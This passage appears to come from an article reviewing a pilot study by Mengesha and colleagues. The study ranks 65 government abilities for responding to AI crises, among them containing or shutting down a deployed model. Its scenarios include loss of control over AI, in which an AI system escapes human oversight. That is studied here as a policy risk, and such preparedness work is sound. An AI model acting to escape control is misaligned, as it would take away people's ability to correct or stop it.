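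They then listed 65 response abilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, they asked whether an ability applied, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A government can use the grid to choose abilities by whatever rule it prefers. The "no-regret" rule, for example, counts the scenarios in which an ability helps without serious side effects. A stricter rule counts only those in which it could change the course of the crisis.

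The team rated only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. All but one of the 13 generally needed preparation before a crisis. Existing institutions could cover some of the biological and cyber scenarios but did worse on loss of control and concentration of power.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, a government's response required 12 of the 13 abilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a government that is good at most parts of a response could still fail. If each ability worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only 28% of the time.

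Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the rankings hold up, governments could act before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The agreement among the five rules they compared is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of them require the same minimum effectiveness score. When they counted only decisive abilities, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%, the highest share.

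The researchers also gave the ratings themselves, often for actions no government has tried. They acknowledge that their scenarios fit rapid AI progress better than slow progress, so choosing them brings back some of the forecasting that the method is meant to avoid. American disaster planning had the same problem, with 12 of 15 national scenarios involving terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities towards it. The pilot usefully demonstrates the method, but it is weak evidence about what any government should buy.

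### Does this avoid the hard choices?

Preparing for every scenario could let officials spread money thinly and avoid controversy. Ranking the abilities reduces the first risk, because no government can afford all 65 and officials can use the ranking to decide which to leave out. The second risk remains at the top of the ranking, since few people object to better coordination. Containing a deployed model is more controversial because it may require the power to make a company shut the model down. The Fable 5 order showed how much that power can harm hospitals and other users who did nothing wrong.

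Choosing the rule is hard. Shutdowns look unattractive under a rule that excludes any ability with side effects for third parties, but essential under one based only on the worst scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues leave that decision to governments. They also don't say when to pay for expensive preparations, so officials would still need thresholds for those and would still argue about who decides that a threshold has been met.

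Governments can take some inexpensive steps now. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which companies and foreign regulators it could call on. They cite a Chatham House study that found governments had built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19, although they had needed them beforehand. The legal power to shut down a model takes longer to settle. Lawmakers would have to decide who may use it and on what evidence, how a company can appeal, and who compensates its customers if the order was a mistake.
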